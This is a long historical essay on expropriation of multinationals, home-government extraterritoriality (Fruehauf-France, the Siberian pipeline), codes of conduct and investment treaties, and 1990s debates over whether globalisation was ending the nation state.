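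Mahdavi dates a nationalisation by the founding of a national oil company, which is easy to observe but does not always involve a seizure. Norway, for example, founded Statoil in 1972 without taking fields from anyone.

High prices matter because many contracts did not allow for them. If copper prices jump and the mine from the earlier example earns 60 million dollars a year, a contract that gives the host a fixed 10 million leaves the company with 50. *Price or politics* (Duncan 2006) found that expropriations in developing countries' minerals industries were also associated with price booms. But Iran nationalised when oil was cheap. Mahdavi points out that over the preceding two decades Iran's oil had consistently brought more to Britain than to Iran, while Saudi Arabia and the United States had shared the profits of Saudi oil almost equally. The Saudis began nationalising only in 1974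 and finished in 1980. A comparison of only two countries is suggestive at best, though it fits what Iranian politicians were complaining about at the time.

By 2012 national oil companies controlled between 73 and 95 per cent of the world's oil reserves, depending on how one counts fields shared with private operators. But owning the oil did not always mean being able to produce it, and Brazil, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates have relied on other companies to operate fields in return for a share of the profits. Kobrin noted that drilling in deep water and extracting the remaining oil from old fields required so much new technology that the multinationals regained some of their bargaining power.

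### Copper and telephones in Chile

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won Chile's presidential election in 1970. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, compares him with three other Latin American presidents who were drawn to state ownership: João Goulart of Brazil, Juan Perón of Argentina and Víctor Paz of Bolivia. Their armies at first deferred to all four and eventually overthrew them. Only Allende expropriated foreign businesses in every major part of the economy. Kennedy argues that he did so because American companies still dominated Chile's copper industry, on which the country depended. In the other three countries, the state had already taken over such industries, or foreigners had never dominated them.

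Chile nationalised its big copper mines in 1971, including those of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Theodore Moran, in a study summarised by Eden and her colleagues, found that Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile beforehand and recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no domestic allies, and Allende's government paid it nothing. Moran concluded that a mining company cannot move its mine but can arrange for others to suffer if the government takes it. Luck and politics also played some part, because the military government that replaced Allende in 1973 later agreed to compensate Anaconda as well.

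The most notorious company in Chile was International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate that owned about 70 per cent of the Chilean telephone company and expected Allende to take it. Hearings before a US Senate subcommittee in 1973 revealed that ITT had offered the American government up to a million dollars in 1970 to help keep him out of office. The offer went through John McCone, an ITT director who had run the CIA. The government did not take the money, but ITT passed several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Allende's conservative opponent, and the CIA advised it on how to do so. Allende won anyway, and in 1971 his government took over the management of the telephone company.

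Critics of multinationals came to cite ITT as the standard proof that these firms could threaten a sovereign state, and the scandal helped advance the United Nations' work on rules for them. The case is clear evidence that a firm would interfere in a foreign election to protect its property, but weaker evidence that a firm could direct its home government. President Nixon had his own reasons for opposing Allende and ordered the CIA to try to keep him from taking office. ITT also had to ask Washington for help because it could not stop a Chilean official from taking charge of the telephone company on its own. The distinction may have mattered little to Allende's government, since the company and the US government were both working against it.

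### Counting the takings

Most of what is known about the overall pattern of expropriation comes from a count that Kobrin began and other scholars extended. Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, presented expropriation as one of several means by which governments tried to make subsidiaries follow national policy instead of their parents' global plans. He counted acts, each defined as the forced sale or surrender of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates therefore counted as one act, as did Chile's seizure of Anaconda's copper business.

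The unit avoids treating a tea estate as the equal of a giant mine, but it can count similar takings differently. A government that takes one bank a year for three years commits three acts, while one that takes all three together commits one. An annex to the 1974 United Nations report, which used a different unit, lists 875 cases of nationalisation in 62 countries between 1960 and the middle of 1974. Nobody could establish the total value of the property taken. GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment* (1977), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that meaningful and complete figures were virtually impossible to obtain even for American property.

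Kobrin's count shows few takings in the early 1960s, a rise from the middle of the decade, a peak in the mid-1970s and then a steep fall. *Expropriation as an attempt to control foreign firms in LDCs* (Kobrin 1984) extended the series to 1979, by which time the decline was plain. Kennedy's total, which includes the years up to 1985, is 598 acts in 79 developing countries, an average of 23 a year. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (Minor 1994) continued the count and confirmed Kobrin's expectation that takings would keep falling. There were only three in the nine years from 1984 to 1992.

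Forecasters predicted expropriation no better than they had predicted the growth of multinationals. Jodice (1980), in *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968-1976*, used recent figures to predict that national control over foreign investment would remain an important concern for international business. Expropriations were already declining when the article appeared. Minor, writing when they had almost ceased, thought they were unlikely to return in the near future, but they soon began to increase.

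Christopher Hajzler extended the series to cover 1993 to 2006. He found that takings had risen since the mid-1990s, though they remained rarer than in the 1970s, and that they followed mineral prices. Mining and oil were the most exposed, accounting for 44 per cent of all acts of expropriation between 1990 and 2014, according to Akhtaruzzaman and colleagues, who also found that takings had become more common in electricity, water and telecommunications. Their data leave out creeping expropriation, in which a government changes taxes or contracts until the business is worth little to its owner but never takes the title. For example, they would not include a government that took 29 of the mine's 30 million dollars in tax.

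### Why the takings stopped

The fall in expropriations can be reconciled with Vernon's argument that bargaining power shifts towards governments. Governments were getting better at running mines and oilfields throughout the 1970s, and Kobrin, whose reasons Kennedy summarises, thought this growing competence was the main cause of the fall. Governments had acquired enough trained administrators to regulate foreign firms and no longer needed to own them. One reason is that taxing a firm could bring in more than owning it. In the mine example, a government that could earn 20 million dollars a year by running the mine itself can threaten to seize it, and so get 25 million in tax from a company that runs it better. Seizing the mine would cost the government 5 million a year.

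Kobrin gave three other reasons. By 1976 governments had nationalised almost all of the mining and oil that mattered most to them, colonial rule was becoming more distant, and poor countries needed more foreign capital after the oil shocks and as their debts grew. Kennedy accepted the first two reasons but doubted the third.

His doubt came from studying which governments had expropriated. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in the 79 countries, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts. Those 28 had taken businesses in every major sector. Most had come to power by coup or revolution, or at independence, in countries where foreigners owned a great deal. He argued that mass expropriation was a political reaction against depending on foreigners, and that debt, by increasing that dependence, should sooner or later provoke more expropriations.

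These figures also weaken the count of expropriations as a test of the obsolescing bargain. If a new government seizes every foreign bank, plantation and insurance company shortly after independence, the amount each firm has sunk in the country explains little about the seizures. Part of the rise and fall reflects the end of the European empires, a one-time event.

Kennedy's best case against Kobrin is Iran. Iran had an administration unusually capable of regulating foreign firms, yet its revolutionary government expropriated them on a huge scale in 1979 and 1980. Kobrin could reply that the revolution had driven out many of the officials with that expertise. Kennedy thought this was irrelevant because the revolutionaries wanted the Shah's foreign allies gone and were not choosing between policy instruments. He is probably right about Iran, but the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary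 finance ministry behaves.

The timing helps to separate competence from debt as explanations for the decline in expropriations. Expropriations had collapsed by the end of the 1970s, and the international debt crisis began in August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not meet its payments. The crisis came too late to start the decline, but it could explain why expropriations stayed so rare for the rest of the decade, when governments needed new loans and investors and were selling state companies to raise money.

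Host governments' share of American companies' mining and oil profits fell from 52.1 per cent in 1982 to 28.1 per cent in 1999, which suggests that states did not simply replace seizure with taxation. In sub-Saharan Africa the share fell from 59 to 16 per cent. McMillan and Waxman calculated these figures, which cover taxes, royalties and profit-sharing, from confidential reports that the companies file with the US government. Lower tax receipts accounted for nearly all of the overall decline, which they connect with growing competition among governments to attract mining investment.

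Cheaper oil explains some of the decline. Oil cost much less in 1999 than in 1982, and in the same data each dollar off the price is associated with a loss of about 0.6 percentage points in the host's share, so a drop of 20 dollars would account for half of the decline. The data also cover only affiliates in which American companies held a majority, so they exclude any government that had nationalised all its oil and kept all the profit. The figures describe the terms that states gave to firms they still wanted, and those terms became far more generous.

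McMillan and Waxman's results also modestly support Vernon. As the obsolescing bargain predicts, a company whose costs were entirely sunk gave up a larger share than a company with no sunk costs did. The difference was about 5.6 percentage points, which is small compared with a fall of 24 points.

Each explanation probably applies to a different period. In the late 1970s governments stopped seizing firms largely because they had taken what they most wanted and could tax and regulate the rest. In the 1980s and 1990s many of them taxed lightly because they were short of money and competing for the same investors. Firms had gained bargaining power by then because many governments wanted what firms offered and had less to bargain with, not because firms had escaped any state's law.

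Kennedy's warning about ownership proved more accurate than his warning about debt. There was no general revolt by debtors, and the later rise in expropriations coincided with higher mineral prices. In 1992 he had singled out President Menem's plan to sell Argentina's state oil company, YPF, as "a very risky course indeed", because it would return a politically sensitive industry to private and perhaps foreign owners. The Spanish company Repsol bought control of YPF in 1999, and Argentina took it back in 2012, when oil was over 100 dollars a barrel.

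## Home governments and international rules for multinationals, 1964 to 1998

Expropriation usually set a host government against a foreign owner, but disputes over multinationals in rich countries more often set two governments against each other, with each giving the same company conflicting orders. Kobrin cites two counts of such disputes. Jack Behrman examined 16 transatlantic conflicts over multinationals, and in 12 of them the United States was trying to apply its Trading with the Enemy Act to business done abroad. David Leyton-Brown studied 61 public disputes in Canada, Britain and France, most of which also involved a government applying its laws outside its own territory.

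Sixteen is a small number, and both lists leave out the poorer countries, where governments were taking foreign property in the same years. They also miss any dispute that stayed private. Still, if most public disputes in rich countries were of this kind, they are weak evidence about whether firms could defeat states, because a state won either way.

### Sixty trailers for China

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed the president to ban trade with particular countries during a war or a national emergency. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. The Treasury's rules banned trade with China and North Korea, and later with North Vietnam. They applied to American citizens and companies, and to any company anywhere that Americans owned or controlled.

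In December 1964 the French truck maker Berliet ordered 60 trailers from Fruehauf-France to send to China. France had recognised the Communist government in Beijing that January and was encouraging the trade. But the American company Fruehauf owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France and controlled five of the eight seats on its board. When the US Treasury heard about the order, it told the American parent, not the French company, to have the contract cancelled or face penalties, and the parent passed the instruction on.

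Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to release it from the contract, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary of the French judgment, Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of the subsidiary's exports. Cancelling the contract would have exposed Fruehauf-France to damages of more than five million francs, and over 600 people would have lost their jobs if it had collapsed.

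The French directors, who were in the minority, went to the local commercial court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May 1965. The judges relied on a French doctrine that lets a court overturn a majority's decision when it goes against the company's interest. They thought the American directors had acted only to avoid personal liability in the United States, and they did not need to decide how far American law reached. The Treasury then ruled that Fruehauf had not controlled its subsidiary while the administrator was running it, so nobody had broken the rules.

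This was a clear but unusual defeat for the American order. Kobrin reports that from the 1950s to the 1970s American parent companies mostly did stop their subsidiaries from trading with banned countries. In *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation*, the lawyer Corcoran explains why the public rarely heard about it. The law carried fines of up to 10,000 dollars and up to ten years in prison. Corcoran doubted that a court would punish a parent company simply for owning shares, but the Treasury never had to test this because the threat of bad publicity or lost government contracts was enough to make companies comply.

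The method worked so quietly that Canadian politicians hardly knew about it. In July 1958 Lester Pearson, who had been foreign minister until the previous year, had to ask in parliament when Washington had passed the law. The trade minister could say only that it was before June 1957. A year later another member read out letters from companies in Canada that had turned away Chinese orders. One of them, a sandpaper maker in Ontario, said its American affiliation made such a sale impossible.

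The Aluminium Company of Canada had no parent company. Americans held most of its shares, but in small lots, so Corcoran doubted that the rules applied to it. Nevertheless, during the recession of 1958 it refused a Chinese order worth a million dollars because it worried about its sales in the United States. Canada freely set its own policy on China, but it had lost some control over whether companies in Canada would act on that policy.

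Canadian complaints did have some effect. When the United States banned trade with Cuba in the 1960s, it exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Corcoran thought this was largely because of the trouble in Canada. Other governments also used firms in this way. During the oil embargo of 1973, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states got the Western oil companies to keep almost all Arab oil from reaching the boycotted countries. Here the pressure came from host governments and worked through the companies' own tankers and sales offices.

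### The Siberian gas pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's military rulers declared martial law and suspended the independent trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American companies from selling it equipment for moving oil and gas. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks were financing it, European gas companies had agreed to buy the gas, and European factories were making the turbines and compressors. American officials feared that their allies would come to depend on Soviet energy and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on its army. The Europeans replied that their suppliers in North Africa and the Middle East had not been reliable either.

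In June 1982 Reagan widened his ban on selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union so that it covered the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It also covered foreign companies with no American owner that made equipment under an American licence, even if they had signed their contracts before the ban. The administration argued that licensed technology still belonged to its American owner and so remained under American law abroad. Later American controls on the advanced chips that AI companies use relied on a similar idea.

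*Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984) describes the case of Dresser-France, a Texan firm's subsidiary that was making 21 compressors for the pipeline with technology its parent had licensed to it in 1976. The French government ordered it to deliver them, and on 26 August 1982 three left for the Soviet port of Riga. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department applied for an order cutting Dresser-France off from all American goods and technical data, and got it the same day. By early October the United States had imposed similar penalties on five more companies in France, Italy, Scotland and West Germany for their part in the project.

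The European governments resisted the controls. Britain directed four companies to carry out their contracts, and the Italian and West German governments encouraged theirs to do the same. A Dutch court ruled that the American ban did not excuse the Dutch subsidiary of an American company from delivering. On 13 November Reagan withdrew the controls, although the Soviet Union had conceded nothing over Poland. American officials told Congress that the two rounds of controls had cost the United States about 1.45 billion dollars.

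Appleton sets three conditions for such a ban, including that it keeps the goods from reaching the target country and that the target cannot easily buy something comparable elsewhere. The first condition had usually held in the 1950s because parent companies obeyed, and host governments either did not notice or did not think a few orders from China were worth a dispute. In 1982 the host governments cared a great deal about the contracts and acted at the same time.

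The administration told an American court that Dresser-France had encouraged the French government to issue its order. It also produced testimony that the head of the Dresser division responsible for the subsidiary could have made it obey the American controls and chose not to. If so, the firm wanted to make the sale, and the French government was willing to order it to. Dresser could not have prevailed over Washington alone. It twice asked the American courts to lift the penalty while the case went on, and lost both times. The European governments were mainly responsible for the victory, with the company as a willing ally.

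Home governments had not lost their hold on firms abroad. In 1968 France tried to limit American reach with a law that barred its shipowners from handing documents to American regulators, and in 1980 it widened the law to cover evidence for foreign lawsuits in general. Huneke, in *Is Foreign Bribery Jurisdiction an Element of Economic Sovereignty?*, finds that neither version held the Americans back. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States more than the annual budget of the French justice ministry as a penalty for breaking sanctions. The bank was easier to threaten than a factory that had already built its compressors, because it needed to handle dollars.

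### Why every company belongs to some state

Both governments could claim authority over Dresser-France because a multinational is made up of companies that particular states have created. Suppose ten people each put a million euros into a shipping business, which then sinks another firm's tanker and owes 50 million. If a state has incorporated the business, it is a legal person separate from its owners, so the tanker's owner can take only the 10 million in the business. If no state has, the ten investors are partners, and the tanker's owner can also claim their personal property, including their houses.

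The investors cannot get the first result by agreement among themselves, because the tanker's owner never signed anything. They need a rule that binds outsiders and courts that will enforce it, so in practice companies incorporate under some state's law. A treaty could create companies directly, as George Ball wanted, but states would have to sign it and their courts would have to apply it. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Since 2004 a business there has been able to become a "European company", but it still has to register in a member state.

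The law is less clear about which state a company belongs to. Appleton lists four possible tests: where the company is incorporated, where it has its main office, who owns and controls it, and where it does most of its business. Dresser-France was French by every test except ownership. A Liechtenstein company owned almost all of it, and a company incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in Dallas owned the Liechtenstein company. The Reagan administration relied on ownership. But three days before the administration extended the pipeline ban, the US Supreme Court had ruled that a Japanese trading company's New York subsidiary was American because it was incorporated in New York.

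The International Court of Justice had considered a similar question in 1970, in a case about a company that was incorporated in Canada, did business in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders. It gave a good deal of weight to incorporation but found that no absolute test was generally accepted.

One of Kobrin's main reasons for thinking that the older multinationals left sovereignty intact is that they had to incorporate somewhere, and so owed their legal existence to states. This is a good argument against the idea that a firm could escape every state's law, but a weaker argument that states could control firms. A firm doesn't have to incorporate its companies where its factories or customers are. Dresser, for example, chose Liechtenstein, presumably because it saw some advantage there.

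### Codes of conduct

Vernon thought governments should resolve overlapping claims by agreeing on who could regulate what. But most of the rules that governments tried to write dealt with how firms should behave.

The United Nations acted first. Chile complained there about ITT in 1972, and by 1975 the UN had a Commission on Transnational Corporations, made up of governments, and a Centre on Transnational Corporations with its own staff. ("Transnational" is the UN's word for multinational.) The Centre collected information about the firms and advised poorer countries on contracts and investment laws. This narrowed the gap in knowledge that had worried writers at the start of the decade.

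The commission's main task was to write a code of conduct. In early 1979, Niehuss expected a draft within months, but governments were still arguing over it thirteen years later. Developing countries wanted the code to restrain firms, while Western governments wanted it to restrain governments as well, above all by committing them to pay compensation under international law when they took foreign property. Vernon had thought an early agreement unlikely, because developing countries pressed one another to stay hostile to the firms and so could not bargain realistically.

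By the time that pressure eased, many of the same governments were competing for investors, so there was little demand for the code. The negotiators gave up in 1992. That year the UN also closed the Centre as a separate body, and it later moved the Centre's work to UNCTAD, which is why UNCTAD now publishes the standard figures on foreign investment. The code never took effect, but the Centre did strengthen host governments a little while it existed.

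The OECD's member governments, which were home to most of the large multinationals, finished their own code, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in 1976. The United States had at first opposed a single set of rules. According to Niehuss, it wanted the OECD's existing committees to deal separately with matters such as tax and competition, and it wanted members to promise to treat foreign firms like their own. It eventually accepted the single code, while the other members refused to make any meaningful promise about equal treatment or about the subsidies they used to attract investors. Vernon concluded that the guidelines "leave largely unresolved most of the underlying problems".

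The OECD guidelines were voluntary, but a determined government could use them to win concessions. In 1977 the American engineering company Badger closed its Belgian subsidiary, which could not afford the severance pay that Belgian law required. Because of limited liability, the parent owed the workers nothing. Belgium took the matter to the OECD, which would not pass judgement on a named company. But the other governments accepted that a parent might sometimes have to help in such cases, and Badger's parent paid part of the bill. The guidelines therefore strengthened states slightly, though Belgium relied more on embarrassing the company than on the law.

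### Investment treaties and the failed global agreement

Governments were much more successful at writing rules that protected firms. In a bilateral investment treaty, two countries promise to protect each other's investors, typically by compensating them for expropriation, treating them fairly and letting them take their profits home. Many of these treaties let a company bring a claim against the host government before international arbitrators, without going through the local courts or asking its own government for help. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959. The UN counted fewer than 400 at the end of the 1980s and more than 1,800 ten years later.

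The treaties were a response to the obsolescing bargain. In the copper mine example, the government later raised its take from 10 million dollars a year to 29 million. If arbitrators find that this broke a treaty, the government may owe the company up to 19 million for each remaining year, enough to cancel its gain. The treaty therefore strengthens the firm once it has built the mine, but it can also help the host beforehand. A company that feared seizure without compensation would offer the government only about 5 million a year at the outset, while one that trusted the treaty completely would offer the full 10 million.

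In his last book (1998), Vernon took the spread of these treaties as a sign that the balance had tilted towards the firms. But according to Eden, he thought the treaties promised little and were fragile and easy to breach. They turned out to be stronger than he thought. After Argentina seized control of YPF in 2012, Repsol brought a claim under the treaty between Spain and Argentina, and in 2014 Argentina settled for bonds worth about 5 billion dollars, roughly half what the company had asked for. Argentina also wanted foreign partners for its shale fields, so the treaty was probably not the only reason it paid. Even so, Repsol did much better than Anaconda, which Chile paid nothing in 1971.

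The treaties also gave firms access to international tribunals, which was one half of a deal that Vernon had proposed in 1978. Latin American governments had long held that foreign owners must take their disputes to local courts, a position known as the Calvo doctrine. Vernon suggested that developing countries might give up this position and accept an international tribunal. In return, home governments would stop backing subsidiaries diplomatically and using them to carry out policy abroad. Niehuss describes the home governments' side of the deal as agreeing to "orphan" the subsidiaries.

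In the 1990s one developing country after another accepted arbitration. Home governments usually agreed to stay out of a dispute during arbitration, but they kept using firms as instruments of policy. In 1992 Congress extended the Cuban embargo to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 also threatened Canadian and European firms that did business with Cuba, even those with no American owners. The European Union responded by forbidding its companies to comply.

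That quarrel carried over into the last attempt at common rules. In 1995 the OECD's members began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which would have combined the main protections of the bilateral treaties in one text, extended them among the rich countries and let other countries join. European governments wanted it to rule out measures like Helms-Burton. France wanted to exempt films and other cultural goods, and other governments had their own long lists of exceptions. A draft leaked in 1997, and campaigners around the world organised against the agreement over the internet, which was still new to most people.

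They could point to Canada, which had accepted similar rules in the North American Free Trade Agreement. Ethyl, an American company, brought a claim against Canada for banning imports of a fuel additive it made. In July 1998 Canada dropped the ban and paid Ethyl about 13 million US dollars. A Canadian trade panel had also ruled against the ban, so Ethyl's claim may not have been decisive, but people understandably thought a company had overturned a national law.

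France withdrew from negotiations on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in October 1998, and they ended in December. The agreement would have strengthened firms, and its failure left states with powers they would otherwise have signed away. Vernon, whose book came out that autumn, concluded that the world was "not ready, if it ever will be" for a strong global agreement on multinationals. The failure is some evidence against the idea that firms direct their home governments, because the governments negotiating were home to most of the world's large multinationals and still could not agree.

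It is only modest evidence, because firms had less to gain from this agreement than from the earlier treaties. Courts in Germany or Canada already protected foreign property reasonably well. Companies most wanted protection in countries where they did not trust the courts, and by 1998 they had obtained it in many of them through separate treaties.

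## The end-of-the-nation-state predictions of the 1990s

While governments were failing to agree on rules for investment, many writers again declared the nation state finished. In 1995 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published *What Future for the State?*, a special issue of its journal that included essays called "The Diminished Nation-State" and "The New World Order, Incorporated". Robert Gilpin, who in the 1970s had traced the spread of American firms to American power, did not share this view but offered an explanation for it in *Global Political Economy* (2001).

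Gilpin argued that during the Cold War the United States and its allies usually put military cooperation ahead of their economic disputes. The end of the Soviet threat gave them less reason to do so, just as formerly communist and developing countries were opening their markets. The failure of Soviet planning also persuaded many people that markets should decide most economic questions. By then, industrial countries had cut their average tariffs from about 40 per cent to 6 per cent over half a century, and computers had made it much easier to move money and manage distant suppliers.

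The supposed cause of the state's decline had changed as well. Around 1970 most writers pictured a headquarters in New York or Detroit giving orders to subsidiaries in many countries. Writers in the 1990s wrote more about currency traders, chains of independent suppliers and alliances between firms that did not own one another. This made the claim harder to test, because these groups had no common headquarters or single aim against which to measure their success over states.

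### Ohmae's borderless economy

Kenichi Ohmae, who ran the Japanese offices of the consulting firm McKinsey, made the boldest case. In *The Interlinked Economy*, an article for the magazine *Chief Executive* from about 1990, he asked which country IBM Japan belonged to. It had 20,000 employees and $10 billion in sales, and it earned almost a third of IBM's worldwide profit. He answered that it belonged to neither Japan nor the United States, and that treating companies as national would soon be obsolete.

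*The End of the Nation State* (1995) extended the argument from companies to countries. Ohmae called states "little more than bit actors" in the world economy. He thought elected governments had become machines for handing out benefits, and that national averages hid more than they showed. For example, output per person was 317 dollars in China as a whole but 5,695 in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. He expected the useful economic units of the future to be "region states", such as San Diego and Tijuana together, which would look to the world market before their national capitals.

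Ohmae also thought that capital markets had become too big for governments to control, and he cited the attacks on European currencies in 1992. Britain, for example, had promised to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks. A fund could borrow 100 million pounds and sell them for 278 million marks. If the pound held, the fund could buy the pounds back at nearly the same price and lose little more than the interest. If the pound fell to 2.50 marks, the fund could buy them back for 250 million marks and keep 28 million. Because the likely loss was so much smaller than the possible gain, many funds made this bet, and the Bank of England had to buy the pounds they sold. On 16 September the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent, announced a further rise to 15, and stopped defending the pound that evening.

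The traders had clearly defeated the government, but only on its promise to defend the pound. Once Britain abandoned that promise, it could set interest rates to suit its own economy, and by January 1993 it had cut them to 6 per cent. Economists had been saying since the 1960s that governments would run into trouble if they tried to combine free movement of money, a fixed exchange rate and their own interest rates.

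Ohmae's examples of region states also depended on states more than he acknowledged. Shenzhen was rich by Chinese standards because the central government had made it a special economic zone in 1980 and let foreign firms invest there on terms it refused them elsewhere. Factories moved to Tijuana because wages were lower on the Mexican side of a border that most Mexican workers could not freely cross. Without the border, companies would have had much less reason to put factories there.

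His argument about statistics was stronger. If an American company makes chips in Malaysia and sells them in Osaka, they do not appear in American exports to Japan, so the trade balance is a poor measure of how well American firms are doing. But a government with misleading trade figures can still tax the company or stop the sale. Only a few years earlier, Dresser's French subsidiary had been caught between two governments because both thought its nationality mattered a great deal.

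Some of Ohmae's forecasts were precise enough to check. He expected the interlinked economy to be fully formed around 2005, with a structure above governments to regulate it, and thought that a third of the tax he paid in Japan might then go abroad. Nothing like this has happened, even in the European Union, where states have pooled their powers the most. The Union's budget is about 1 per cent of its members' income and their taxes are about 40 per cent, so roughly a fortieth of the tax goes to the Union. In 2005, Ohmae published *The Next Global Stage*, which its publisher advertised with the words "The fall of the nation-state".

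### Authority that nobody picked up

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, thought that states were losing power but would not disappear. The opening chapter of her 1996 book *The Retreat of the State*, *The declining authority of states*, argued that heads of government might be the last to notice that they no longer had the authority over economies that they once had. She judged authority by whether governments could get the outcomes they wanted, which is close to what "autonomy and control" mean here. According to a review of the book, she thought some of this authority had passed to multinational firms and some to markets, where nobody exercised it, leaving what she called a "yawning hole of nonauthority".

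This idea explains the 1992 crisis better than Ohmae's does. The funds that sold pounds did not then decide Britain's monetary policy, and most had no opinion about it. In the 1997 article *The Erosion of the State*, Strange listed things that states now did less well or had less need to do: fight wars, keep the value of money steady, and provide welfare. A government that no longer had to defend its citizens from invasion, and could not protect their savings or jobs, had less to offer them in return for obedience.

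Strange's last major statement of the argument, *The Westfailure system* (1999), concentrated on finance. She pointed out that international regulators had not foreseen the Asian crisis of 1997, in which foreign lenders pulled their money out of Thailand, Indonesia and their neighbours. That year the Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates bank supervision, announced that it would let banks supervise more of their own risk. Strange compared this to turning poachers into gamekeepers. The British bank Barings had collapsed two years earlier because its managers had not wanted to know how one of their traders in Singapore was making so much money.

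Later events support about half of this. The financial crisis of 2008 bore out her warning that supervisors were trusting banks too much. Yet when the American insurer AIG was about to fail, only the state could save it, and the Federal Reserve took nearly 80 per cent of the company in return for a loan of 85 billion dollars. In September 1998 Malaysia, whose prime minister had blamed foreign speculators for the crisis in Asia, restricted the movement of money out of the country and fixed its exchange rate for almost seven years. Thailand and South Korea recovered without such strict controls, so Malaysia's may not have helped much. But Malaysia was able to impose them, which many people at the time thought impossible.

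Strange was least convincing when she extended the argument to everything states do together. She cited the ozone layer as an environmental problem that the system of states could not solve. But governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases destroying it, and rich countries had largely stopped making them by 1996, at some cost to the chemical firms that sold them. Her claim about greenhouse gases has held up much better.

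David Korten's *When Corporations Rule the World* (1995) was more pessimistic. Korten, who had taught at Harvard Business School and worked for years on development programmes in Asia, thought that large corporations had escaped the communities and governments that once restrained them, and that trade agreements were making this permanent. He relied partly on misleading rankings that compared companies' sales with countries' GDP.

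Korten's more interesting argument was that the managers of global firms were trapped too, whereas Barnet and Müller had written in 1974 as if those managers were in charge. One of his examples was Pacific Lumber, a Californian company that had cut its redwoods slowly enough for the forest to recover and kept a well-funded pension plan. In 1986 a financier bought it with borrowed money, roughly doubled the rate of cutting, and took the surplus out of the pension fund. A company that gives up profit to protect its workers or its forest has a lower share price than it could have, which makes it attractive to a buyer who would take that profit.

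The Pacific Lumber case is good evidence that financial markets can override a company's managers but poor evidence that companies can override a state. The takeover was legal under American law, which Congress could have changed. In 1999 the federal and Californian governments paid about 480 million dollars to protect the oldest part of the forest, so the public got what it wanted, though at a high price. Korten evidently thought governments still had such power, because most of his remedies required them to use it. He wanted them to tax speculation, limit companies' political rights and favour local businesses.

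### Kobrin's five channels

Kobrin had concluded that the multinationals of the 1960s and 1970s left sovereignty intact, but around 2000 described five ways in which globalisation might weaken it.

He began with the depth of economic integration. When countries were linked mainly by trade in goods, a government could regulate trade at the border and leave its domestic laws alone. Once firms make things in many countries, a rule about food safety or fuel additives also affects foreign investors, who can object to it, as Ethyl did in Canada. Domestic policy then becomes hard to separate from foreign policy.

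Kobrin next considered the cost of new technology. Suppose a maker of advanced chips needs to spend 2 billion dollars a year on research and can afford to spend a tenth of its sales, so it needs sales of 20 billion. If the largest national market is worth 30 billion and three firms share it equally, each gets 10 billion, and none can survive without selling abroad. A government that confines its chip firm to the home market will soon have an outdated firm, so it depends on companies that operate in other countries.

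Kobrin also thought that networks were replacing corporate hierarchies. The US government could press Fruehauf's headquarters because the headquarters could give orders to its French subsidiary. Nike, by contrast, bought its shoes from independent factories and may not have known much about conditions in them. Alliances between companies posed a further difficulty for governments, since an alliance may have no obvious home government.

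Campaigners had meanwhile learned to organise across borders online, as they did against the investment agreement, and private bodies were making decisions that governments used to make. Since 2005, for example, the European Union has required its listed companies to follow accounting standards written by a private board in London. But the Union approves each standard before it takes effect there, and it left out the parts of one standard that its banks disliked.

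The last channel was the internet, which Kobrin considered the most important for the future because firms that sold online might no longer need states to grant them access to territory. A government can stop software disks at customs much more easily than it can stop a download. Kobrin gave the example of a programmer in New Delhi who edits a program on a computer in New York. The work creates value, but neither government may know about it, let alone agree on which of them may tax it. He thought sovereignty might come to mean only "a very prominent seat at the table".

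These channels have fared differently since 2000. One of Kobrin's examples of commerce moving online was a purchasing network for General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler. American and German competition authorities examined it before it opened as Covisint. It never became the market its founders had planned and was sold off within a few years. Online sales have grown enormously, but governments found ways to apply their laws to them. In November 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary and French customers, contested the order in American courts but banned such items from its auctions within weeks.

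The argument about technology has held up best. Advanced chips have become so expensive to make that only a handful of companies produce them, and governments depend on those companies. It is less clear that this dependence favours the firms, since it has also given governments a strong reason to intervene.

### Replies from the defenders of the state

The British scholars Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson challenged the factual basis of these predictions in *Globalization in Question* (1996). They argued that the world economy had been about as open before 1914 as it was in the 1990s, and by some measures more so, and that investment flowed mainly among rich countries. They also examined the sales, assets and subsidiaries of several hundred large multinationals from the main industrial countries, and found that most of the business was still in the home country or its region. They concluded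 that truly stateless firms were rare, and that the governments of the largest economies could still regulate markets if they acted together.

Their evidence strongly countered Ohmae's claim that companies had lost their nationality. Kobrin agreed that the older multinationals had kept theirs, citing a 1992 article by Yao-Su Hu whose title describes global corporations as "national firms with international operations". But firms' business has since become less concentrated at home. UNCTAD's index for the 100 largest non-financial multinationals, which averages the foreign shares of their assets, sales and staff, rose from about half in 1990 to over 60 per cent in the 2010s.

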